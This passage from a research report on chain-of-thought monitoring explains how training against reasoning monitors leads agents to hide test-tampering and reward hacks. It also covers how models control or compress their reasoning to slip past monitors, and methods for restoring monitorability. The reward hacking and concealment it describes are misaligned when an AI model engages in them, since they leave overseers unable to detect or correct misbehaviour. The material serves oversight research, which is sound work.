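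UK AISI's results suggest that more tasks now fall into that category. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve problems that take people about 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. UK AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors.

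### Control over the reasoning text

OpenAI's CoT-Control suite measures how well a model can control its chain of thought. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the model's reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot follow a simple rule about its reasoning probably cannot deliberately disguise that reasoning either.

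Models control their reasoning less well when it is long, so scores are comparable only at similar lengths. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. At around 5,000 tokens, Sol's rate in OpenAI's earlier card was 1.3%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate as 0.3% at 10,000 characters. UK AISI also tested the two newest models, and Astra again scored higher, following the instruction in 93% of samples compared with 48% for Sol. Control again weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

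The other developers report smaller changes or none. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview when using the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found no increase in control from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

A model's ability to control its reasoning does not show that it uses this ability to mislead monitors. Davies and Bearman note that the model would also have to choose to obscure its reasoning and still complete its task. But Astra can use this control to lower its measured monitorability. On the impossible coding tasks, a reasoning-only monitor caught fewer of Astra's hacks when Astra was told to be less monitorable than when it was told to be more monitorable. Sol's results hardly changed. A good score on such tests is therefore weaker evidence if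 the model might have a reason to influence the score.

OpenAI has not established why Astra gained so much control. The increase was especially large during reinforcement learning and came alongside Astra's growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text by grading it, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase.

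## What happens when training penalises visible reasoning

A developer whose monitor catches most hacks might use the monitor's verdicts in training, so that the agent loses reward whenever its reasoning looks suspicious. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite several earlier experiments in which such training lowered monitorability. The agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by behaving as before while producing reasoning that the monitor accepts. In the second case, the hacks continue and the monitor catches fewer of them.

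### Two ways to earn the same reward

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* divides the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on what the agent finally produces, and a chain-of-thought reward, which depends only on the text of its reasoning. With o for the output and z for the reasoning,

total reward = R_output(o) + R_reasoning(z)

The model earns the output reward by passing the tests, and its reasoning reward falls when a monitor penalises its reasoning. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning matches the output.

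In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts with above-average reward more likely. Suppose the coding agent with the delivery-date function makes four attempts. Each attempt gets one point if all the tests pass and one point if the monitor accepts the agent's reasoning.

| Attempt | Tests | Monitor | Total | Compared with average |
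|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair that works | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Honest repair that fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tampering, reasoning flagged | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tampering, reasoning accepted | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |

Training reinforces honest repairs and undetected tampering equally, so which becomes more common depends largely on how often the agent produces each. If honest repairs rarely work, most of the attempts that training reinforces will be undetected tampering. Doubling the penalty would not help, because it does not apply to attempts that the monitor accepts.

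The penalty also stops affecting behaviour once the monitor accepts every attempt. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average, so the point that every attempt gets from the monitor cancels out. The rewards then differ only by test results, and tampering scores higher than an honest repair that fails.

False alarms make the problem worse, because the agent also loses a point when the monitor wrongly flags an honest attempt. This gives the agent a reason to avoid suspicious-looking text even when it has done nothing wrong.

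### A coding agent trained against its monitor

Anwar and colleagues tested such a penalty on the simple Python problems mentioned earlier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw two tests for each problem, while a third, held-out test helped show whether its code was a general solution. Code that passed both visible tests but failed the held-out one counted as a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a small set of test-hacking examples so that it would try hacks as well as genuine solutions.

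They then rewarded the model for passing the revealed tests and added a bonus when a reasoning-only monitor, also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged that the model was not hacking. The table compares this version with the two already described, which were trained without the bonus. Results are averaged over three runs of each version, near the end of 1,500 training steps.

| Reward | Hacks | Genuine solutions | Monitor accuracy |
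|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed tests | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Revealed tests and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| All three tests | 7.0% | 78.3% | 92.1% |

The monitor's bonus reduced hacking, and genuine solutions rose from 3% to 25%. But the monitor's accuracy fell to 28.5%, hardly better than the 28.0% it would have scored by clearing every run. Without the bonus, the monitor made at most 75 errors in 1,000 runs, so it missed at most 75 hacks. With the bonus, assuming few false alarms, it missed about 700, at least nine times as many.

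For roughly the first 400 steps, the model hacked less and less. It then went back to hacking as its reasoning increasingly passed the monitor. A developer who had stopped early could have concluded that the penalty worked. We would expect this reversal if the monitor's point had begun to cancel out.

Adding the held-out test to the reward worked far better than adding the monitor. Only developers who can check the work properly can add such a test, and they have less need of a monitor.

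In their follow-up paper, Anwar and colleagues trained a model in the same way and selected a checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in training) that often hacked without revealing it. They used this checkpoint to test ways of restoring monitorability. It hacked in 86.3% of runs. A reasoning-only monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks and flagged 2.9% of the other runs.

In 1,000 runs, that means flagging about 12 of 863 hacks and 4 of 137 other runs. About 75% of the flagged runs were hacks, compared with 86% of all runs, so a flag was slight evidence that a run was not a hack. These figures describe one checkpoint, which the researchers chose because its reasoning concealed so much. They show how bad the outcome can get, but the averages in the table are a better guide to the training's usual effect.

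### Mathematics and formal statements

In a second environment, the same model answered difficult mathematics problems. The scoring program accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the instructions included hints to help the model discover this. Anwar and colleagues found that when the model was trained on the task reward alone, it hacked in 99.1% of runs and the monitor was right in 31.9%. When they added the monitor to the reward, the model still hacked in 96.9% of runs, and the monitor's accuracy fell to 6.4%.

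Nearly all of these runs were hacks, so the monitor's accuracy gives a close estimate of its catch rate. It caught about 32% of hacks without the penalty and between 3% and 7% with it. The penalty removed most of the monitor's ability to detect hacks, but even without it the monitor missed about two thirds of them.

The third environment shows that a penalty can even increase hacking. The model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It earned the task reward if Lean accepted the form of its translation, so an empty statement unrelated to the original could earn the reward. A language model judged whether each translation was faithful, so these labels are less certain than those from the Python tests.

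| Agent and reward | Hacks | Faithful translations | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, task only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B-IT, task only | 83.2% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B-IT, task and monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

False alarms may explain the rise in hacking. In the Qwen runs with the penalty, 1.6% of outputs were not hacks. The monitor's total accuracy was 0.8%, so it must have flagged at least half of these non-hacks while catching under 1% of the hacks. A penalty that falls mainly on attempts that aren't hacks directly rewards hacking. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because we can't tell from the final figures whether the monitor was already this inaccurate when hacking began to rise.

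Readable reasoning was no protection in any of these environments. Anwar and colleagues had another model score the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, the two conditions that Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues set for a monitorable chain of thought. Legibility stayed at about 4 with and without the penalty. On the mathematics problems, coverage rose from 2.1 to 3.3 when the monitor was added to the reward, even though the monitor then missed far more hacks. On the Python problems, coverage rose from 0.8 to 1.7. The larger number of honest solutions could explain some of the Python increase, but this explanation fits the mathematics increase less well, because the mathematics model hacked almost as often as before. A developer who checked only whether the reasoning looked clear and complete would have thought it had improved.

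These experiments used small models, and most of the results concern the monitor used in the reward. A stronger monitor, or one the agent had not trained against, might have caught more. The researchers also made the hacks easy to find. The results therefore show that a penalty can have this effect, but not how often it would in a developer's ordinary training.

### A general penalty on revealing reasoning

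A developer could also penalise reasoning for revealing anything at all. OpenAI did this experimentally with a model about the size of o4-mini. Monitorability fell sharply, at first mainly because the model's reasoning became shorter. A developer can easily notice that stage by measuring the length of the reasoning. Any further loss of monitorability would be harder to spot if the reasoning stayed the same length.

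Anwar and colleagues created comparable pressure with simple equations. They rewarded a model for giving the right answer and for reasoning that led the monitor to predict a wrong one. The reward is artificial, but it directly tests how much an agent can achieve while leaving its monitor uninformed.

For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the average response shrank from about 150 tokens to 100. The monitor predicted failure in almost every run, but the model still solved almost 60% of the equations. Its accuracy had fallen from nearly 100% because it could not reliably solve them with less written work. The 7-billion-parameter version misled the monitor almost completely and lost less accuracy, because a larger model can do more of the work without writing it down.

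Anwar and colleagues then changed the monitor's instructions to prepare it for incomplete reasoning. The larger model took much longer to get past this monitor, but eventually misled it in 90% of cases. Better instructions delayed the loss of monitorability but did not prevent it, because the reward still favoured misleading the monitor. (The analysis covers only runs in which the models kept to the required format, which separated reasoning from answers.)

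A lower score for a reasoning-only monitor does not show how much worse a full-transcript monitor will perform. The full-transcript monitor may still detect the misbehaviour from the actions, unless harmless-looking reasoning leads it to excuse them. The equation and Python experiments don't resolve this for tool-using agents because the monitors in those experiments read only the reasoning.

### What happens to a merged score

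When reasoning has lost its signal, a combined monitor can do worse than an action-only one, as the earlier example with two suspicion scores shows. Sabotage raised the action score by 1.5 and the reasoning score by 2.0, and the best weighted sum caught 57% of sabotage at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose that training against a monitor cuts the increase in the reasoning score from 2.0 to 0.3, while sabotage still raises the action score by 1.5, the errors remain independent, and innocent runs score as before.

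If the developers keep the old weights, the merged score is still 1.5A + 2.0R and the threshold is still 5.82. The average score of a sabotage run is now

1.5 × 1.5 + 2.0 × 0.3 = 2.85

compared with 6.25 before. The threshold is 1.19 standard deviations above this average, so the monitor catches only about 12% of sabotage. The action score alone would catch 20%. More than half of the total weight is on a score that now contains very little information, so its random variation drowns out much of the evidence in the actions.

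Refitting the weights puts 83% of the weight on actions and 17% on reasoning, and raises detection to 21%. This corrects the loss caused by the outdated weights, but it can't recover the evidence missing from the reasoning. Monitoring both reasoning and actions now raises detection by about one percentage point over monitoring actions alone.

With these numbers, the old merged score becomes worse than the action score alone when the reasoning signal falls below 0.75. The reasoning can still contain useful evidence at that point, even though including it with the old weights makes the score worse.

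The signal could even become negative. In the obfuscating checkpoint from the Python experiments, the monitor flagged 1.4% of hacks and 2.9% of other runs. If its verdicts came from normally distributed scores like those in this example, these rates would correspond to a signal of about −0.3. The table compares the designs at both levels, with each design flagging 1% of innocent runs in total.

| Design | Reasoning signal 0.3 | Reasoning signal −0.3 |
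|---|---|---|
| Action score alone | 20% | 20% |
| Reasoning score alone | 2% | 0.4% |
| Flag if either is high | 15% | 14% |
| Flag only if both are high | 10% | 3% |
| Equal average | 15% | 7% |
| Old weights | 12% | 5% |
| Refitted weights | 21% | 21% |

The either rule performs comparatively well but still worse than the action score alone, because half of the permitted false alarms go to a monitor that catches almost nothing. The refitted weights reach 21% in the last column only by treating suspicious-looking reasoning as a sign of innocence. That rule would be fragile, so a cautious developer would give the reasoning no weight and accept 20%.

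Ordinary monitoring statistics would hardly reveal the problem. In 100,000 runs with 100 cases of sabotage, the old merged score would have correctly flagged 57 cases before the change and 12 after it, with 999 false alarms both times. The total number of flags would fall by about 4%. The false positive rate on innocent runs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it stays at 1%.

Developers would therefore need new labelled bad runs whenever training might have changed the agent's reasoning. The agent must produce these runs after the training, since earlier runs would still contain the old signal. A test with only 20 staged sabotage runs can reveal a loss of this size, because the merged score would catch about 11 of them with the reasoning signal at 2.0 and about 2 with it at 0.3. Estimating the new weights accurately would take many more runs.

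### How far narrow pressure spreads

In a second run on an o4-mini-sized model, OpenAI penalised reasoning about only three topics. This degraded monitorability on 1 of the suite's 13 evaluations. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a model can learn to leave a few subjects out of its reasoning and still show its reasoning about others.

This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single run. If the 13 evaluations were independent and each had a 5% chance of appearing to decline through random variation, at least one would appear to decline about 49% of the time. A larger model or longer training might also spread the effect further. Anwar and colleagues didn't test whether the effect spreads to other kinds of task, because they trained and tested each model on the same kind.

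Serious damage can also barely change an average if it is narrow. If 13 evaluations each scored 0.80 and one fell to 0.20, the average would be about 0.75. A developer who had penalised visible reasoning about a topic would need to look at the evaluations that cover that topic. If none of the 13 covered it, all the scores could remain stable while the monitor lost its evidence on it.

This matters outside experiments because developers have accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found that some of its training graders could read its models' reasoning, but concluded that this was unlikely to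 have substantially affected monitorability.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Stable monitorability scores make a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but the review describes a narrower loss that the scores could miss. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the training runs whose reasoning the grader could see, and the grader lowers the reward only in that 0.1%. The model might learn to stop mentioning such aims without otherwise changing its reasoning.

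The affected grader handled 1.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the scenario would involve 15 runs in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 0.0015%.) OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that the training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals, or something similarly concerning.

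Even then, a monitor might still catch harmful actions, because the model would probably still reason openly while carrying them out. The developer would mainly lose early evidence of the model's goals. A test that measures only how well monitors detect bad actions would not show that loss.

Nobody has established how much pressure it takes to damage monitorability. Redwood Research suggests that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens. The grader handled 1.5% of runs. If access to the reasoning changed the score in 1% of those, the pressure would have covered 1.5 billion tokens. That is a tiny share of the total, but it could exceed the amount of training in almost all published experiments on the subject. The ten trillion is a guess, and the estimate assumes that weak pressure over many runs adds up in the same way as strong pressure over a few.

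OpenAI's own experiments reassured the reviewer about the features of reasoning they tested, such as how confident it sounds, but other features may change at different speeds. A model might need a lot of training before its reasoning became less informative overall, and much less before it stopped making a rare kind of remark that lowered its reward every time.

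## Loss of visible reasoning without a direct penalty

An agent's reasoning can become less informative even if no monitor or grader ever scores it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes several ordinary training and design choices that could cause this. Some of these also remove evidence from the agent's final answers, so a developer can't assume that the action transcript will supply the evidence missing from the reasoning.

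### Rewards on final answers

The same weights usually produce an agent's reasoning and its final answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding answers for looking good can therefore change the reasoning too. If training teaches the coding agent not to tell the user "I changed the expected dates", the agent may also become less likely to write that in its reasoning.

Reinforcement learning could also have this effect because it strengthens or weakens whole attempts, including their reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader reads only the final message and deducts one point if it admits tampering. An agent that tampers admits it to the user half of the time if its reasoning mentioned the tampering, and 10% of the time otherwise. Tampering attempts then lose 0.5 points on average if the reasoning mentions the tampering, and 0.1 if it doesn't. Training therefore discourages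 mentioning the tampering in the reasoning as strongly as a direct penalty of 0.4 points would, even though the grader never sees the reasoning.

An action-only monitor also loses evidence in this example. The tool calls still show the edit to the test file, but the final message no longer explains it.

Yan and Hewitt cite two papers on how rewarding a model's outputs can obscure its visible reasoning. *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* covers the effect itself, and *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks* covers its spread to tasks outside the training.

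Human raters can create a less direct link between the reasoning and the reward. If they see the reasoning while comparing answers, it may affect which answers they prefer. A reward model trained on their choices can then pass on this influence, even if it scores only answers.

### Length penalties

Developers penalise long reasoning because every extra word uses computation. Korbak and colleagues class this penalty as direct supervision of the reasoning, but it applies to the text's length, not to what the text reveals.

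Suppose the coding agent passes the tests twice by tampering with them. The first time, it writes out why it is changing the expected values before it edits the file, and the second time it makes the edit without comment. A length penalty gives the second attempt a higher reward because it is shorter and the explanation wasn't needed to pass. An honest repair may need several paragraphs of reasoning, and the agent would fail more often without them. Length penalties may therefore remove evidence of simple hacks sooner than they remove the reasoning behind difficult work.

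In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues tested how compression affects GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI. They trained it for 200 steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a length penalty that depended on whether the answer was correct. A judge model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. The score for each piece of reasoning was the geometric mean of the two ratings.

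| Test questions | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The score fell most on GPQA-Diamond, the test closest to the training questions, but it also fell on competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If legibility stayed at 4 on GPQA-Diamond, coverage must have fallen from about 3.6 to 3.0, meaning that the reasoning was still easy to follow but left out more of the steps behind the answer.

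These scores measure the quality of the reasoning text, not how well a monitor detects sabotage. Quality scores and detection can move in opposite directions. Anwar and colleagues' mathematics model gained coverage while its monitor missed more hacks. The compressed model was answering ordinary questions, so the experiment does not show how many hacks a monitor would have missed.

Compression probably makes detection harder too, since Guan and colleagues found that agents were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Wang and colleagues also cite Bryce Little's 2026 paper, *Length penalties make chain-of-thought less monitorable*.

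### Fixing only what the monitor finds

A developer may use a monitor to find flaws in training tasks and fix them before the next run. Korbak and colleagues warn that repeating this over several runs could put evolutionary pressure on the reasoning, even though the monitor's verdicts never enter the reward.

Suppose an agent exploits scoring flaws in 100 training tasks and its reasoning reveals the exploit in 80 of them. A monitor that reads only the reasoning flags those 80 tasks, and the developer fixes them. In the next run, only the other 20 tasks are exploitable, and the agent hacks them without revealing it. Training now has much less hacking to reinforce, but the monitor's catch rate has fallen from 80% to zero. A developer who saw the flags stop might conclude that all the hacking had stopped.

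Visible reasoning about hacks can disappear even if the agent's reasoning habits have not changed, because the developer removed the hacks that appeared in the reasoning and left the rest. Further training can then make the agent less likely to reveal its hacks, since it still rewards only those the reasoning does not mention. The same selection occurs if a developer trains several candidate models and discards those whose reasoning looks suspicious.

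Checking the actions as well would leave fewer silent hacks undetected. If an action-only monitor independently found 60% of the exploits, it would find 12 of the remaining 20, leaving eight. It would find fewer if the silent hacks were also harder to recognise from the actions. Korbak and colleagues present selection across runs as a possibility but do not measure its size.

### Silent hacks under the task reward alone

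Anwar and colleagues conclude that obfuscation can arise without any pressure on the reasoning. In the versions trained on the task reward alone, the monitor caught about 32% of the mathematics hacks and at most 19% of the Lean hacks. It caught at least 92% of the Python hacks, so a flawed reward did not always lead to silent hacking.

When the researchers read the mathematics and Lean outputs, they found reasoning that looked genuine and included correct intermediate steps, followed by an output that exploited the flaw. Both hacks take almost no planning, since any negative number or an empty formal statement could earn the reward. The mathematics model's instructions stated that solutions involving negative numbers would earn higher rewards, so the model did not need to work out the exploit in its reasoning. The Python hacks had to fit particular tests, which may be why the reasoning revealed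 them more often.

It is harder to show that the reasoning became less revealing during training. In the Lean runs with Gemma-4-12B-IT, monitor accuracy fell from 73.5% at the start to 17.1% at the end, while hacking rose from 5.6% to 83.2%. But a monitor that caught 5% of hacks and cleared 78% of runs without hacks throughout training would have had nearly the same accuracy at both points. Its accuracy would have fallen only because hacks became more common. The Gemma figures show that most of the final hacks went undetected, but not that the monitor could have detected such hacks earlier.

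Anwar and colleagues' estimate of how much the reasoning reveals about the output also suggests that the flawed reward weakened the link between the two on the mathematics problems. The estimate was −0.116 nats for the model trained on the flawed reward and −0.011 for one rewarded only for correct answers. (True information cannot be negative, but the estimate can be because it is a lower bound.) In the Lean runs with the Qwen model, the estimate was 0.019 under both rewards, which gives no sign of a weaker link there.

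The outputs in these experiments would have given an action-only monitor useful evidence. A reader who compares a formal statement with the original mathematics can see when the mathematics has been left out. One negative answer is weak evidence unless the reader can solve the problem, but hundreds in a row would be a clear warning.

### Two large training runs at OpenAI

Korbak and colleagues also worried that much more reinforcement learning might make reasoning harder to read, because a reward for correct results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning legible. But OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in the training of two frontier models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and then largely held, with a dip in the Codex Max run. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of current frontier models.

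The early rise could have come from longer reasoning. The dip is hard to interpret without repeated runs. A score can also appear to fall late in training because the model has almost stopped misbehaving, as happened in the sandbagging test described earlier.

Two runs show that large-scale reinforcement learning does not always destroy monitorability, but they provide little evidence about how often it does. If half of all such runs caused a serious loss, two independent runs would both avoid it 25% of the time. If three quarters did, the figure would be about 6%. These two runs are also weaker evidence than two independent tests, because they came from the same company and may have shared much of their training method. OpenAI later reported a substantial decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, so stable results for earlier models don't guarantee the same for the next one.

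The OpenAI runs do not contradict the results of Anwar and colleagues, who tested each model on the flawed task it had trained on. OpenAI used a broad suite, and an agent could keep a stable average across it while exploiting a few training tasks with flawed scoring and leaving this out of its reasoning. To detect that, a developer would have to check the monitor on those training tasks, using labels that do not depend on the agent's reasoning.

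### Models that do more work between words

Most language models use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers before the model produces each word. Korbak and colleagues explain that information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. A design that fits more steps between words weakens this requirement, and a model that reasons entirely in numerical states might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

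The looped models that Wang and colleagues tested in October 2026 take more steps before each word by reusing their layers. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, for example, has 48 layers and normally uses them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers, or 384 with eight passes. The number of passes can change without retraining, so the researchers could compare the same model at different depths.

They also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. With ordinary prompts, a reasoning-only monitor scored 81% on the looped model and between 66% and 77% on the others. The models differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show that looping helps monitoring. It also gives no sign that a looped design alone makes a model harder to monitor. But Nick Kuhn and colleagues, in a September 2026 post that Wang and colleagues cite,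 reported that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable in one setting.

Changing the number of passes gives a cleaner test. The monitor had to detect whether the model had used a cue in the prompt, such as the user's suggested answer or a stated preference. The table shows the monitor's scores for the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, with four and eight passes. These scores do not count false alarms.

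| Task and prompt | Action-only | Reasoning-only | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgment, ordinary prompt | 93% → 32% | 99% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| User preference, ordinary prompt | 46% → 3% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Engineering, ordinary prompt | 34% → 23% | 71% → 64% | 78% → 69% |
| Logic, instructed not to reveal the cue | 3% → 4% | 78% → 42% | 78% → 60% |
| Average of eight tasks, ordinary prompt | 33% → 17% | 71% → 69% | 74% → 71% |
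| Average of eight tasks, instructed not to reveal the cue | 21% → 14% | 63% → 58% | 65% → 63% |

Shorter reasoning does not explain the lower reasoning-only scores. When the smaller model was told not to reveal the cue, its average output grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens between four and eight passes, while its success rate on the tasks hardly changed. In examples from the logic, science and engineering tasks, the model with more passes more often treated the user's suggested answer as a check on its own work or did not mention it. A developer who tracked only the length of the reasoning would have missed this change.

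On the legal and preference tasks, the reasoning still revealed the cue, but the final answers often did not. The prompts asked for a choice and some explanation. In one preference example, the final answer shrank from 156 tokens with four passes to six tokens with eight passes, leaving only the letter of the chosen option. In a legal example, it shrank from 109 tokens to six. These short answers gave an action-only monitor no explanation of the model's choice. Wang and colleagues selected these examples as illustrations and did not find the same shortening in every run, so shorter answers are a plausible but unproven cause of the lower scores.

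The larger model did not show this overall loss in the action record. With ordinary prompts, its average action-only score was 36% with four passes and 37% with eight. With instructions not to reveal the cue, the action-only score stayed at about 22%, while the reasoning-only score fell from 64% to 60%.

Both records can weaken together, as they did on the engineering task. With an ordinary prompt, the smaller model's scores fell under all three views, and a monitor that read the full transcript lost nine percentage points. Most of the other large declines affected one record much more than the other. On the legal and preference tasks, a full-transcript monitor could rely on the reasoning when the final answer no longer explained the choice.

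On the logic task, the answer alone revealed almost nothing about the cue, so the full-transcript monitor had little other evidence to use when the reasoning became less informative. With eight passes, it still scored 18 points higher than the reasoning-only monitor. Seeing the answer next to the reasoning may have helped it recognise the cue's influence. It may also have been more likely to flag any run, which would not lower this score.

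## Methods for keeping both channels informative

Developers can avoid directly causing a loss of visible reasoning by not basing rewards on the content of the reasoning. They can't prevent every loss, because some come from rewards on final answers or from a model's design.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Restraint means neither rewarding nor penalising an agent for what it writes in its reasoning. Guan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning then gives the agent no incentive to omit or encode the information a monitor needs. Writing down a plan may help the agent earn its reward, and training would then make such text more common. Restraint also makes a drop in the monitor's flags better evidence that misbehaviour has fallen, because training never rewarded the agent for satisfying that monitor.

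A developer who follows this rule will give full reward to some known hacks. Suppose the monitor finds, in the delivery-date agent's reasoning, a plan to change the expected values. Taking away the point for that run would penalise the reasoning, so the developer has to let the agent keep it. This gives up a signal that is useful at least in the short term. In the Python experiment, the monitor's bonus led to more genuine solutions, and Anwar and colleagues found that monitor pressure also slowed the rise of hacking on the mathematics and Lean tasks before the models learned to get past the monitor. As a compromise, the developer can penalise only the hacks that an action-only monitor finds. This uses part of the signal, but penalising outputs can also put pressure on the reasoning.

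Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI and other developers do not put direct pressure on the style or content of reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they call this boundary "porous". Besides the spread from final answers, they mention deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, in which one training step favours reasoning with particular content. The accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that a developer can also break the rule without noticing. Outsiders can't check whether a developer follows it. When Davies and Bearman rated 21 possible disclosures about monitorability, they gave "optimization pressure on CoT" the lowest mark for external verifiability, 1 out of 5.

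### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Restraint does nothing for an agent whose reasoning has already become uninformative. Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that pushes in the opposite direction from a monitor penalty, by favouring reasoning from which a reader could predict the output. It needs no labelled misbehaviour and no monitor. For each prompt, training proceeds as follows:

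1. The model makes n attempts, each consisting of reasoning z and an output o.
2. For each output, the developer calculates how probable the model finds it after its own reasoning, and how probable it finds the same output after the reasoning from each of the n attempts.
3. The reasoning earns a reward if it makes its own output more probable than the average over all n pieces of reasoning does.

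In symbols, the reward for attempt i on prompt x is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ln P(o_i | x, z_i) − ln((1/n) × Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output. Dividing by it removes the incentive to write long outputs.

Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at the delivery-date function, and one of them changes the expected dates. Given the reasoning from that attempt, the model would make this edit with probability 0.8. Given the reasoning from the other three, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is 0.4, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. If the reasoning from that attempt had instead read like a plan for an honest repair, and had lowered the edit's probability to 0.2, the average would be 0.25 and the reward −0.22.

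The reward depends on differences between attempts. If the model is equally likely to make an edit after any of the four pieces of reasoning, each one gets a reward of zero for that edit, whether or not it mentions the tampering. The reward therefore would not encourage an agent that always misbehaves in the same way to reveal its misbehavior.

Anwar and colleagues first added this reward to training that also included a monitor's verdicts. On the Python problems, the model gradually stopped hacking. Hacking never became common on the mathematics problems, and on the Lean task it declined but did not disappear. The monitor stayed accurate on the Python and mathematics problems, so the extra reward prevented the collapse in accuracy that training on the monitor's verdicts had caused without it.

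### Why the method needs a constraint

A model rewarded for reasoning that predicts its output could earn the reward with a private code. For example, an agent could write "I will repair the function" whenever it is about to tamper with the tests, and "I will change the tests" whenever it is about to honestly repair the function. Its reasoning would predict its output perfectly, but a monitor that read the words literally would be wrong every time.

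In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how much training can change what the model does after a given piece of reasoning. They measure the change with the χ² divergence,

D = E[(P_new(o | x, z) / P_old(o | x, z) − 1)²]

where the average E is over the outputs of the original model. Training has to keep D within a budget, ε. To illustrate with only two possible outputs, suppose the original model makes an honest repair 90% of the time after writing that it will. If training lowers this to 80%, D is 0.11. If training reverses the meaning of the sentence, so that an honest repair follows it only 10% of the time, D is 7.1, far over the budget of 0.4 that the researchers used for the Python problems.

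The constraint leaves the model free to change which reasoning it writes. It can keep hacking and say so in its reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or it can switch to reasoning that leads to honest work, which they call replacement. A constraint on the overall mix of outputs would have limited replacement, but it would have let the model change the meaning of individual pieces of reasoning as long as the changes cancelled out.

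In this version, the researchers apply the reward in a separate stage after the main training, without any task reward. They also treat all rewards in the top quarter of each group as equal, to focus training on the least informative reasoning.

### Recovering an obfuscating model

The hardest test used the Python checkpoint that hacked in 86.3% of runs. A monitor caught only 1.4% of the hacks. The table shows results on 192 new problems, with standard errors across training runs.

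| Training | Hacks | Genuine solutions | Hacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint (3 runs) | 10.7% ± 7.5 | 20.7% ± 12.0 | 54.5% ± 4.5 | 20.1% ± 8.5 |
| With the constraint (5 runs) | 26.6% ± 2.9 | 48.6% ± 1.6 | 37.4% ± 7.2 | 3.9% ± 0.8 |

About two thirds of the answers from the model trained without the constraint were neither hacks nor solutions. It had largely replaced hacking with ordinary failure, so training without the constraint seems better only if we look at hacks alone. Its monitor also raised so many false alarms that only 23% of its flags were correct across the three runs combined, compared with 77% with the constraint.

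Much of the improvement came from the model hacking less often. The original checkpoint produced about 850 undetected hacks per 1,000 runs. The constrained model's lower hacking rate alone would have reduced this to about 260, even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks. The improved monitor lowered it further, to about 170.

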